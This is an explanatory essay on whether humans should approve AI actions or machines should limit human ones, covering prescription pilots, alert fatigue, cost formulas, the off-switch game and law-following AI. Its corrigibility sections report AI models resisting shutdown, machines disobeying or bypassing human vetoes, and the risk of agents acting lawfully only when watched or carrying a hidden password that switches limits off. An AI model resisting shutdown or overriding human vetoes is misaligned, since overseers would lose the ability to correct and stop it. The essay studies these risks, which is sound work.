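# Should AI check humans, or should humans check AI? Who holds the veto in shared decisions

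## What the two designs are and how to compare them

When people and automated systems share a decision, usually one party (the proposer) chooses an action and another (the checker) can stop it. Either role can be filled by a human or a machine, which gives two basic designs. Under human approval, an AI system proposes an action, and a person accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. Under a machine limit, a person proposes an action, and an automatic system can warn against it, block it or correct it.

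A drug prescription can go through either design. In September 2026 the company Nolla Health started a pilot in Utah in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician reviews and approves each prescription before it goes to the patient. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the last stage, the physician reviews only a weekly sample. Only the first stage is strictly human approval, because in the later stages the physician can correct a bad prescription and press for changes to the system only after the prescription has gone out.

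In the reverse design, the software checks the human. A hospital doctor types an order for a blood thinner, and the ordering software compares it with the patient's other medicines. If two of them interact badly, a warning appears. Depending on the hospital's settings, the doctor can dismiss the warning with a click, or the software blocks the order until something changes. The software typically uses a list of known interactions, though a trained AI model could do the same job.

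### Four powers behind "the final say"

The final say in each design covers four separate powers, and different parties often hold them.

| Power | AI writes, physician approves | Doctor writes, software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action | The AI system | The doctor |
| Block it | The physician | The ordering software |
| Override the block | Nobody, in the ordinary run: an unapproved prescription does not go out | The doctor, or a pharmacist or specialist, or nobody |
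| Set the limits | The company and the state, which settled the drugs, patients and stages | The hospital, the software vendor and sometimes the legislature |

The proposer has more power than it may seem, because a checker can block a bad prescription but cannot write a good one. The proposal also influences how the checker sees the case. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of police in Durham, England, who used an algorithm to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating.

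A checker's power to block an action depends on what happens when the checker does nothing. FAA's *Automation* (2003) reproduces a widely used ten-level scale of automation in a design standard for US aviation systems. At one level, the system acts only if the user approves. At the next level up, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. The same distracted reviewer, who does neither, would block every action at the first of these levels and none at the second.

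Whoever has the power to set the limits may never see an individual case. North Carolina's legislature passed a law capping opioid prescriptions. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, describes how hospital administrators then built the caps into their record systems, which applied them to doctors through prompts, warnings and pre-filled amounts.

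A dispute in Utah shows how easily people argue past each other when they do not separate these powers. In another of the state's pilots, an AI chatbot called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every renewal in the first phase, and that the head of the state's medical licensing board had learned of the program from the news. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension and objected that nobody had consulted the board. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician reviewed every refill. Both statements can be true, because the board wanted a part in setting the limits, while the department's reply was about who could block a renewal.

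The ten-level scale cannot represent all of this. It runs from a system that offers no help to one that acts alone, with no level at which a machine stops a human. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to any single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. His counterexamples include a self-cleaning oven that keeps its door locked above 600°F and a jet whose reverse thrusters will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. The cook and the pilot are still in control, within limits set by someone else.

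Recent schemes for AI agents do separate permission to take part in an action from permission to carry it out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that may only recommend or propose actions, agents that may act after human approval, and agents that may act alone within set bounds. These levels, too, describe only what a machine may do and don't cover a machine checking a person.

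### Hard blocks, soft blocks and the people who meet them

A hard block is a stop that the person being checked cannot override. A soft block is a warning or stop that the person can override. Hospitals use similar terms inconsistently. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, a soft stop usually requires only that the user acknowledge it, while a hard stop prevents the order from going forward, sometimes with an exception if the user first consults a pharmacist or specialist. If the order can go forward only when the pharmacist agrees, the block is still hard for the doctor, because only the pharmacist can override it. But *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard-stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on. That would include a box that asks "are you in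 compliance?" and accepts "yes", which is a soft block by the definition above. Results reported for "hard stops" in medicine may therefore be results for soft blocks.

A checker, whether human or AI, can let a bad action through (a missed error) or stop a good one (a false block). Each design is also prone to a particular human weakness.

The weakness of human approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The FAA standard divides its effects into errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they accept an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary information. According to the standard, early training may reduce errors of commission among new users but is less likely to help with omissions or with experts' mistakes. The EDPS paper borrows the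 term "quasi-automation" for the extreme case, in which the reviewer adds nothing. It notes another cause besides misplaced trust: operators may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to have been right. A reviewer can therefore have the formal power to block a decision and hardly ever use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out.

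The weakness of a machine limit with soft blocks is alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they get used to dismissing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital alerts, describes a change in both behaviour and thinking. People override more alerts, and they react by rule of thumb instead of weighing each one. The review cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. Part of that evidence is self-reported and comes from a single point in time, so it cannot establish that the alerts caused the difference. The number of alerts is probably not the only cause of fatigue. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its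 Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also complained about timing, such as alerts that appear as soon as they open a patient's chart for another purpose. Some reported less fatigue from plainly useless alerts, because they had never relied on them.

### Fixed rules and learned checkers

A machine limit can use either a fixed rule or a learned checker. For a fixed rule, engineers write the conditions in advance, such as a maximum dose, a maximum order size, or a signal from the landing gear. A learned checker instead relies on the judgement of a trained model. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for office work, between rule-based automation, which suits tasks where people can anticipate and script every scenario, and AI that weighs options and decides what to do next.

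The distinction between fixed rules and learned checkers matters because most of the long record on machine-imposed limits, in cockpits, on trading floors and in hospital ordering systems, concerns fixed rules. We can't assume without argument that its findings also apply to learned checkers.

A fixed rule differs from a trained model in that people can read its conditions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant to make staff verify a patient's home medicines on admission. The alert also went off when outpatient staff opened the record. Another alert, for suicide risk among inpatients, relied on diagnoses in the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission. Anyone who compares the written conditions with the alert's purpose can see what went wrong and how to fix it. A trained model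 has no such conditions to read, so its operators have to estimate its error rates from test cases. Those estimates are reliable only to the extent that the test cases resemble later ones.

A fixed rule also stays the same until somebody edits it. Gaube and colleagues list opacity, probabilistic behaviour and "model drift", a change in a model's performance over time, among the reasons AI is harder to oversee than older automation. They write about AI that humans supervise, but the same properties would also cause problems in an AI that supervises humans. A doctor can learn where a dose ceiling is and work within it, but would find it much harder to learn the limits of a model whose decision may depend on the wording of a clinical note.

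Fixed rules also have a disadvantage, because they catch only the mistakes their makers foresaw. A dose ceiling does nothing about the wrong drug at a permitted dose, whereas a learned checker that reads the patient's notes might notice it. For the same reason, the many irrelevant alerts from today's hospital software are weak evidence that a good learned checker would produce as many. There is little direct evidence yet. The review of hospital alerts mentions machine-learning systems that suppress unhelpful alerts by learning how each prescriber responds, but it reports only that they proved feasible at single sites. Such a system may also learn to hide a correct warning that a doctor habitually ignores.

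Evidence on how doctors and pilots respond to blocks transfers better from rules to models than evidence on how many errors a particular rule caught. If people tire of false alarms because the alarms are frequent and usually wrong, it should make little difference whether a rule or a model generated them.

Many real systems combine learned models with fixed rules. In Nolla's acne system, for instance, a learned model proposes treatments but can select only from those that people approved beforehand. In the first stage, people must also approve its proposals.

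### When a check is worth having

To compare the designs, one needs a common way to count what a check gains and costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed one for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method combines each candidate's rate of misses and false alarms with the probability of a failure and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. A simplified version for vetoes needs six quantities:

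- *e*, the proposer's error rate
- *c*, the share of those errors that the checker catches
- *f*, the share of good actions that the checker blocks
- *L*, the loss from an error that takes effect
- *B*, the loss from a false block
- *k*, the cost of checking one decision

An error occurs with probability *e* and the checker catches it with probability *c*, so checking saves *e·c·L* per decision on average. A good action comes up with probability 1 − *e*, and the checker wrongly stops it with probability *f*, which costs (1 − *e*)·*f·B*. Checking pays when

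*e·c·L* > (1 − *e*)·*f·B* + *k*

Suppose, for illustration, that the proposer errs in 2% of decisions, and that the checker catches 60% of the errors and blocks 3% of the good actions. Suppose also that an error does 20 times as much harm as a false block (*L* = 20, *B* = 1) and that checking uses no resources (*k* = 0). Per decision, the check prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.24 units of harm and causes 0.98 × 0.03 × 1, or about 0.03, through false blocks. The check is worth having because it prevents about eight times as much harm as it causes.

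The checker looks worse to the person being checked. In 1,000 decisions there are 20 errors, of which it stops 12, and 980 good actions, of which it stops about 29, so roughly seven in ten blocks are mistaken. The FAA standard warns that when an event is rare, even a very sensitive warning system will be wrong most of the times it goes off. The checker can still be worth using if errors do enough harm, which at these rates, and ignoring the effort of checking, means about two and a half times as much harm as a false block to break even.

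The same inequality applies to both designs, but different terms matter most in each. Under human approval, *k* is the reviewer's time, which the organisation spends on every decision, good or bad. In the example, the gain disappears if a review costs more than about a fifth as much as a false block. Automation bias lowers *c*. Under a machine limit, *k* is usually close to zero once the system exists, so the result depends mostly on *f* and *B*. The error rate *e* is the AI's under human approval and the human's under a machine limit, and a safer proposer makes fewer errors for the checker to catch. All these quantities vary from task to task, so the answer will too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument and recommends choosing an AI system's autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance.

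A checker that catches nine small errors and misses one disastrous one has a *c* of 90% but may have prevented very little harm, so *c* should be weighted by the loss each error would cause. Where a single error could be ruinous, expected value may be the wrong measure, which is why Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria.

The second is that organisations most often publish the rate at which reviewers agree with the AI, which is none of the six quantities. Nolla has said that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. In another Utah pilot, run by Legion, AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI on over 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and over 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. But an agreement rate doesn't separate the two kinds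 of disagreement, caught errors and false blocks. The checker in the worked example would agree with its proposer about 96% of the time while missing 40% of the errors, and a physician who approved everything unread would agree 100% of the time. To find *e* and *c*, someone has to establish the right answer independently, for example by asking other physicians who have not seen the AI's proposal.

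### What changes when the proposer can override

So far every block has been a hard one. With a soft block, some of the checker's stops do not hold. Let *u* be the share of correct blocks that the proposer overrides, and *v* the share of false blocks that the proposer overrides. If *k* now includes the time people spend dismissing blocks, checking pays when

*e·c*·(1 − *u*)·*L* > (1 − *e*)·*f*·(1 − *v*)·*B* + *k*

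Ideally, people accept the correct blocks and dismiss the false ones, so *u* is near zero and *v* is near one. If they instead dismiss 92% of all blocks, correct or not, the benefit in the example falls from 0.24 to about 0.02 and the loss from false blocks falls from 0.03 to about 0.002. The ratio stays the same, but the net benefit is so small that a little lost time and irritation can outweigh it.

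Whether the proposer should be able to override a block depends on how well they can tell false blocks, which stop good actions, from correct blocks, which stop bad ones. With the example's numbers, and leaving aside the time spent on dismissals, a soft block beats a hard one only if the proposer overrides correct blocks at less than about one-eighth the rate of false ones. Someone who dismisses 90% of the false blocks would have to dismiss no more than 11% of the correct ones. That standard is demanding, and it becomes stricter as errors do more harm relative to false blocks.

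The 92% figure comes from *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which counted 7,098 interaction alerts across 92,272 orders in one hospital and found that doctors overrode 92% of the alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, puts the usual range for medication alerts at roughly 90% to 95%. These rates alone do not show that the doctors were careless. If 92% of the alerts were false and the doctors dismissed only those, the doctors judged every alert correctly. If only 70% were false, as in the worked example, the doctors also dismissed at least 73% of the correct warnings. Researchers have to judge the overrides one by one to tell these cases apart, and the review found that some were inappropriate.

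The terms also affect one another. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones. In the notation above, a higher *f* leads to a higher *u*. A stricter checker can therefore prevent fewer errors. Suppose a hospital widens its rules to flag 80% of errors instead of 60%, which also produces many more false alerts, and doctors respond by dismissing half of the correct warnings instead of a fifth. The share of errors prevented then falls from 48% to 40%.

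## The case for humans approving what AI does

Supporters of human approval usually argue first that people understand circumstances and values that nobody told the system about. They add that only a person can answer for a decision, and that people must be able to stop a system whose goals may be wrong. The first argument depends on how many errors reviewers catch, though the second, in its purest form, does not. The third depends on whether the reviewer's veto will work.

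### What people know that the system was not told

An AI system works from the instructions and data that people gave it, and these always leave something out. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that handles email for the leader of a research group. It has a sound reason for every meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already full. But over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares a great deal about supervising students and would object, but never wrote that priority down.

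A system can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail but was actually detecting snow in the background. A person would recognise a husky in the snow. Human reviewers are useful here because they make different mistakes from the system, even if they do not make fewer. A second copy of the classifier, used as a checker, would approve all of the first copy's errors.

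Some of the missing knowledge concerns values. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people should set a system's goals and keep final authority over decisions that affect life, safety and social justice. They think the public should agree on whether a self-driving car puts its passengers or pedestrians first in a crash, rather than leaving programmers to decide alone. They also insist that people be able to exercise this authority in practice, so if a physician disputes an AI's diagnosis, the system must let the physician change it and must then use the changed version.

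The argument from knowledge is weak where people can tell the system what it doesn't know. Once the group leader writes "never turn away a student without asking me", nobody needs to review the secretary's other refusals for that reason. The argument is much stronger for things people recognise in a particular case but could not have listed beforehand. Baum and colleagues think much of what people value is like that.

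Baum and colleagues' example does not support approving every email, though. A reviewer who saw the refusals one at a time would probably have accepted each of them, and reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of having a secretary. They propose that people set the system's purposes and limits beforehand, specify when it must hand a decision back, and inspect its record afterwards. People would then approve only the decisions it hands back.

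### Someone has to answer for the decision

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. It means that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and bear the moral responsibility for them. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports two recent statements of this principle. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of people by machines a "moral red line". In October, Pope Leo XIV said that well-informed people who are able to intervene must oversee any decision to use force or to put someone's life or freedom at stake.

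Some people think humans should approve what AI does however accurate the AI is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to the Holy See, among others, the position that giving a machine control over life and death is wrong however advanced the machine is. Measuring error rates could neither support nor refute that position.

Their own, more specific account of control starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They derive two conditions for control of machines. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, so that it would change if they did. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand it well enough to be responsible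 for what it does. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible, because the driver chose to drink. If nobody meets the tracing condition, nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm, which is called a "responsibility gap".

Adding a person to the process does not by itself satisfy either condition. A reviewer who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on isn't controlling anything. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

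The conditions also do not require anyone to approve individual actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the relevant reasons may belong to designers, programmers or legislators instead of the operator. Writers on weapons disagree about whether that is enough. Some want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures is sufficient. An argument from responsibility to a veto over each case needs the further premise that cases differ morally in ways nobody could settle in advance. This is plausible for a missile strike, where children may have walked into the target area, but much less so for renewing a routine prescription.

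### The off-switch game

A veto is useful only if the system accepts it. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026, cited in *ShutdownMod*, 2026) found that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist being shut down.

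Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Russell is a co-author, and later developed the idea in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). The game has one human and one machine. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where a negative *U* means harm. It aims to benefit the human but does not know *U*, and has only a set of possible values with probabilities. The human does know whether the action would be good. The machine moves first and has three options:

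- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *E*[*U*], the average of the possible values.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the machine off.

Under the third option, a rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. The result is the larger of *U* and 0, so waiting is worth *E*[max(*U*, 0)] on average.

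Waiting is never worth less than either of the other two options. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0. Because this is true for every value of *U*, it is also true on average, so *E*[max(*U*, 0)] is at least *E*[*U*] and at least 0. If the machine gives some probability to a good outcome and some to a bad one, waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

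Suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | If *U* = +10 | If *U* = −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a rational human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting for the human's decision is worth 4 more than acting, because the human prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. The machine accepts shutdown without a separate instruction because the human's decision to press the switch is evidence that the action was bad. A power cut caused by lightning would not be evidence of that, so a machine would have good reason to guard against it.

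### What happens when the human errs

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

With an error rate of 10%, waiting is still worth 5, compared with 2 for acting. At ε = 0.4 the two are equal, and beyond that the machine serves the human better by not asking. The inequality for when a check is worthwhile gives the same threshold, with *e* = 0.4, *c* = 1 − ε, *f* = ε, *L* = *B* = 10 and *k* = 0. If each request takes one unit of effort from the human, the highest tolerable error rate drops from 40% to 30%.

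When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, waiting for the human is better than acting only if the human's error rate is lower than the machine's estimated probability that the action is bad. If the machine estimates a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 10, acting yields 9 on average, and waiting is better only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. A more confident machine therefore has less reason to ask, while a larger possible loss gives it more. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 10, waiting is better as long as the human errs less than about 34% of the time.

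Constant error rates are a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving one, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human misjudges an action worth +1 or −1 about 45% of the time but one worth +10 or −10 only about 12% of the time. If the machine's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

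Δ = σ²·*E*[π′(*U*)] − |μ|·Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to *U*, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking a human whose choices carry information, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is the machine's expected loss if the overruling were random.

The formula also covers the case in which the machine should not wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure of what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this dependence on uncertainty by proving that, when the human's reasoning is imperfect, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain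 about what the human wants.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. A machine that is less sure than its evidence warrants will be of little use, because it will keep asking about things it could have settled itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the machine could choose from, which suggests that an incentive to ask is harder to preserve in complex work.

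They also acknowledge that the result assumes the human is the machine's only source of information about *U*. If the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn *U*, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, besides calibrated uncertainty in the machine and informative choices by the human.

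### Should a machine obey a fallible person?

Three of the same researchers soon helped to write the main objection. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) point out that a machine that follows every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. In their setup, a human who knows her own preferences gives an order at each step, sometimes a wrong one, and the machine chooses whether to follow it. The machine estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and does what would best serve them. If its model of her is correct and she is not perfectly rational, it does better on average than a machine that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

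The proof requires a correct model, and Milli and colleagues also simulated incorrect ones. In their simulations, the human's preferences depended on certain features of each action, and the machine's model included either irrelevant extra features or too few. With extra features, the machine obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

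Suppose a machine that buys groceries takes account of price and taste but has no way to represent an allergy. Because of an allergy, its owner keeps ordering the more expensive, blander loaf. The machine can only treat these orders as mistakes, so it buys the cheaper, tastier loaf instead. The owner's orders were right, but they looked wrong because the machine had no information about the allergy.

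As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the machine obey at first, for ten orders in their simulation, and check whether its model can explain the human's orders. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the machine should go on obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience".

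Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that even the off-switch result relies too heavily on a correct model. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a human wants from what the human does. In one of Carey's games, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has. There is a 10% chance that a sign error by the programmers makes the machine count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A machine with the error takes the risky action whatever the human says. This causes harm in 5% of games, and the average loss across all games is 2.5, which is more than the human could gain in any one game.

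An off switch does not help if the machine is free to ignore it, because the faulty machine expects a gain of 54 from carrying on. If programmers hard-code the machine to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and shut it down if it takes the risky one. That strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But the protection fails if the machine can find a route to its goal that avoids the point where the stop command works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the program is wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove it. In effect, the human's veto should work regardless of the machine's assessment of the human.

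Milli and colleagues' objection is weaker against vetoes than against orders. A mistaken order can make the machine do something harmful that it would never have proposed, whereas a mistaken veto only prevents something good. A mistaken approval has the same result as letting the machine act alone. This holds as long as stopping is safe. In a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight, a mistaken stop may be as dangerous as a mistaken order.

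### When the machine knows more than its reviewer

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete files on a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Each combination is equally likely. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (−1), but new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5).

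If the assistant always asks, and the user does not know which code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even when the user is perfectly rational and the two have exactly the same interests, they can gain if the assistant sometimes bypasses the veto.

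The assistant can fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user can then approve exactly the matching cases, which raises the average to 2 and leaves every decision with the user. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely have sole authority. They also prove that giving the human only somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, sometimes makes it optimal for the AI to defer less.

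*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where poor communication makes a veto useless. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the human operator cannot see. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her on average and a hazardous one −840, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve. Asking her carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot does not ask, and the load will probably fall. If both sides understand a request for approval as a warning, the robot asks and the operator stops it, but requests cannot serve as warnings if a system asks permission for everything.

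### The premises each side needs

Human approval is justified as a way to catch errors only if reviewers make few enough mistakes for the stakes involved, and either know something the system does not or can get the relevant facts from it. Stopping must also be reasonably safe. Whether real reviewers are accurate enough has to be measured, and the answer varies by task. Letting a machine overrule people is justified only if its model of their wishes includes everything important and its confidence matches its accuracy.

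The assumptions about people are easier to test than the completeness of a model of human wishes. An organisation can count its reviewers' mistakes on cases with known answers, and it can try out the stop command. People testing the model for gaps, however, may have overlooked the same thing as its designers. Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard that catches some gaps, but Carey describes one that it would miss. If the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will appear to predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, and afterwards the machine may choose the bad action every time.

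This is a good reason to start with a human veto where errors could do serious harm, and to relax it only as evidence accumulates. It is a weaker reason to have people approve everything. Carey's argument is for a stop command that works in an emergency, and a system can have one while acting alone most of the time. But a stop command cannot help when an action takes effect at once and cannot be undone, as with a missile strike, so a human has to decide beforehand in those cases.

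## The case for AI and automatic limits on what humans do

The case for machine limits starts from human failures. People get tired, hurry and sometimes cannot act at all, while software can check every action without lapses in attention. A sleeping driver, for example, cannot approve or reject anything. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes safety software that monitors a driver's eyes through a dashboard camera and brings the car to a safe stop if the driver nods off. Supporters add that a machine that can only block actions still leaves people to initiate them.

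### Guardian and Chauffeur

The carmaker Toyota's research arm has two approaches to automated driving, Guardian and Chauffeur. Under Guardian, a person drives while the software runs in parallel and intervenes if it predicts a crash. Toyota Research Institute (2019) describes Chauffeur as full autonomy, which removes the human from driving either everywhere or within set conditions. In a speech that Toyota published, the institute's head, Gill Pratt, said that Guardian was about "amplifying, rather than replacing human ability".

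Pratt argued mainly that Guardian might save lives sooner than Chauffeur. A Chauffeur system has to handle everything a driver meets, such as a policeman who signals cars to stop at a green light, while Guardian can leave such judgements to the driver. Pratt also wanted people to keep the pleasure of driving. The institute planned to offer Guardian as a second safeguard for any company's self-driving system as well, so it would check machines as well as humans.

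Guardian can steer and accelerate as well as block a driver's actions. In one demonstration, a vehicle pulled out from behind a row of parked cars, too late for braking to help, and Guardian swerved into the next lane and back. In another, based on a real three-car crash that a Toyota test car recorded near San Francisco, Guardian's best option was to accelerate away. Pratt believed a future version could have prevented the real crash or made it less severe, though a test-track reconstruction is weak evidence of that.

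In driving, a machine needs the power to act as well as to block, because a car at speed is dangerous when nobody is controlling it. If the driver is asleep, there is no proposed action for a veto to stop. The argument from incapacity therefore supports letting a machine take over in an emergency, which is a greater power than a veto and leaves the driver with less of the initiative.

How much initiative remains depends on how the machine corrects people. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, a study by Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, tested two learned checkers on 83 volunteers in a racing simulator. Both used the same neural network, which estimates how safe each steering, throttle or brake input would be. If *g*(*x*) is the safety margin in the car's present state *x*, and is negative once the car has left the track or hit another, the network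 approximates

*Q*(*x*, *u*) = min{*g*(*x*), max *Q*(*x*′, *u*′)}

Here *u* is the driver's input, *x*′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum is over the next inputs *u*′. *Q* is the smallest margin the car will reach if it takes input *u* now and drives as safely as possible afterwards. A negative value means no later manoeuvre can prevent a failure.

The first checker did not intervene until the margin was about to run out, then took over with its own safest action. The second limited how fast the margin could shrink and applied the permitted input closest to the driver's. It intervened more often, during 30% of the driving time compared with 20% for the first, but its average change to the driver's input was about 40% smaller. Drivers with the second checker had significantly fewer failures than unassisted drivers and did not feel significantly less in control. Drivers with the first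 checker felt less in control than those with the second.

This is good evidence that a learned checker can reduce errors without making people feel that a machine is driving. But it comes from ten-minute sessions in a game, where crashes hurt nobody.

### Pressure and bad intentions

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, applies the argument from human weakness to war. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, he imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van and have to judge a particular van by its movements and surroundings. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model could use them too, and that a decision made under stress and fatigue is a poor safeguard. He proposes that people decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, then monitor the system for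 signs of general failure.

Santoro offers no data on tired soldiers, and his argument fails where the operator knows something the system does not. His argument also supports letting machines act within limits people have set, which is different from having machines check people. Justifying machine checks requires the further assumption that a machine's block would be more reliable than the human's decision in the same moment.

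Another reason for machines to stop people, according to some legal scholars, is that the person giving the order may intend harm. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a special forces team to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could be punished if they obeyed. AI agents trained only to be loyal, which they call "AI henchmen", would have no such reason to refuse. Replacing the soldiers with these agents would remove an existing check, and a limit built into the AI would restore it.

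They propose that AI agents refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. They firmly demand this only of agents that use the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They leave open whether private users should be free to use agents without this restriction. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), the longer article behind the proposal, starts from the fact that people already use computers to commit crimes, and increasingly capable agents could carry out such crimes for them.

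A fixed rule could not do this job, because nobody can write most of the law as conditions in code. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think today's models can interpret legal language well enough to apply it. They acknowledge that training a model to refuse reliably is hard, because it might behave lawfully only when someone is watching, or contain a hidden password that switches the restriction off. An AI's refusal to carry out an unlawful order is still a veto in the sense used here, because the official can give a different, lawful order that the AI does not choose.

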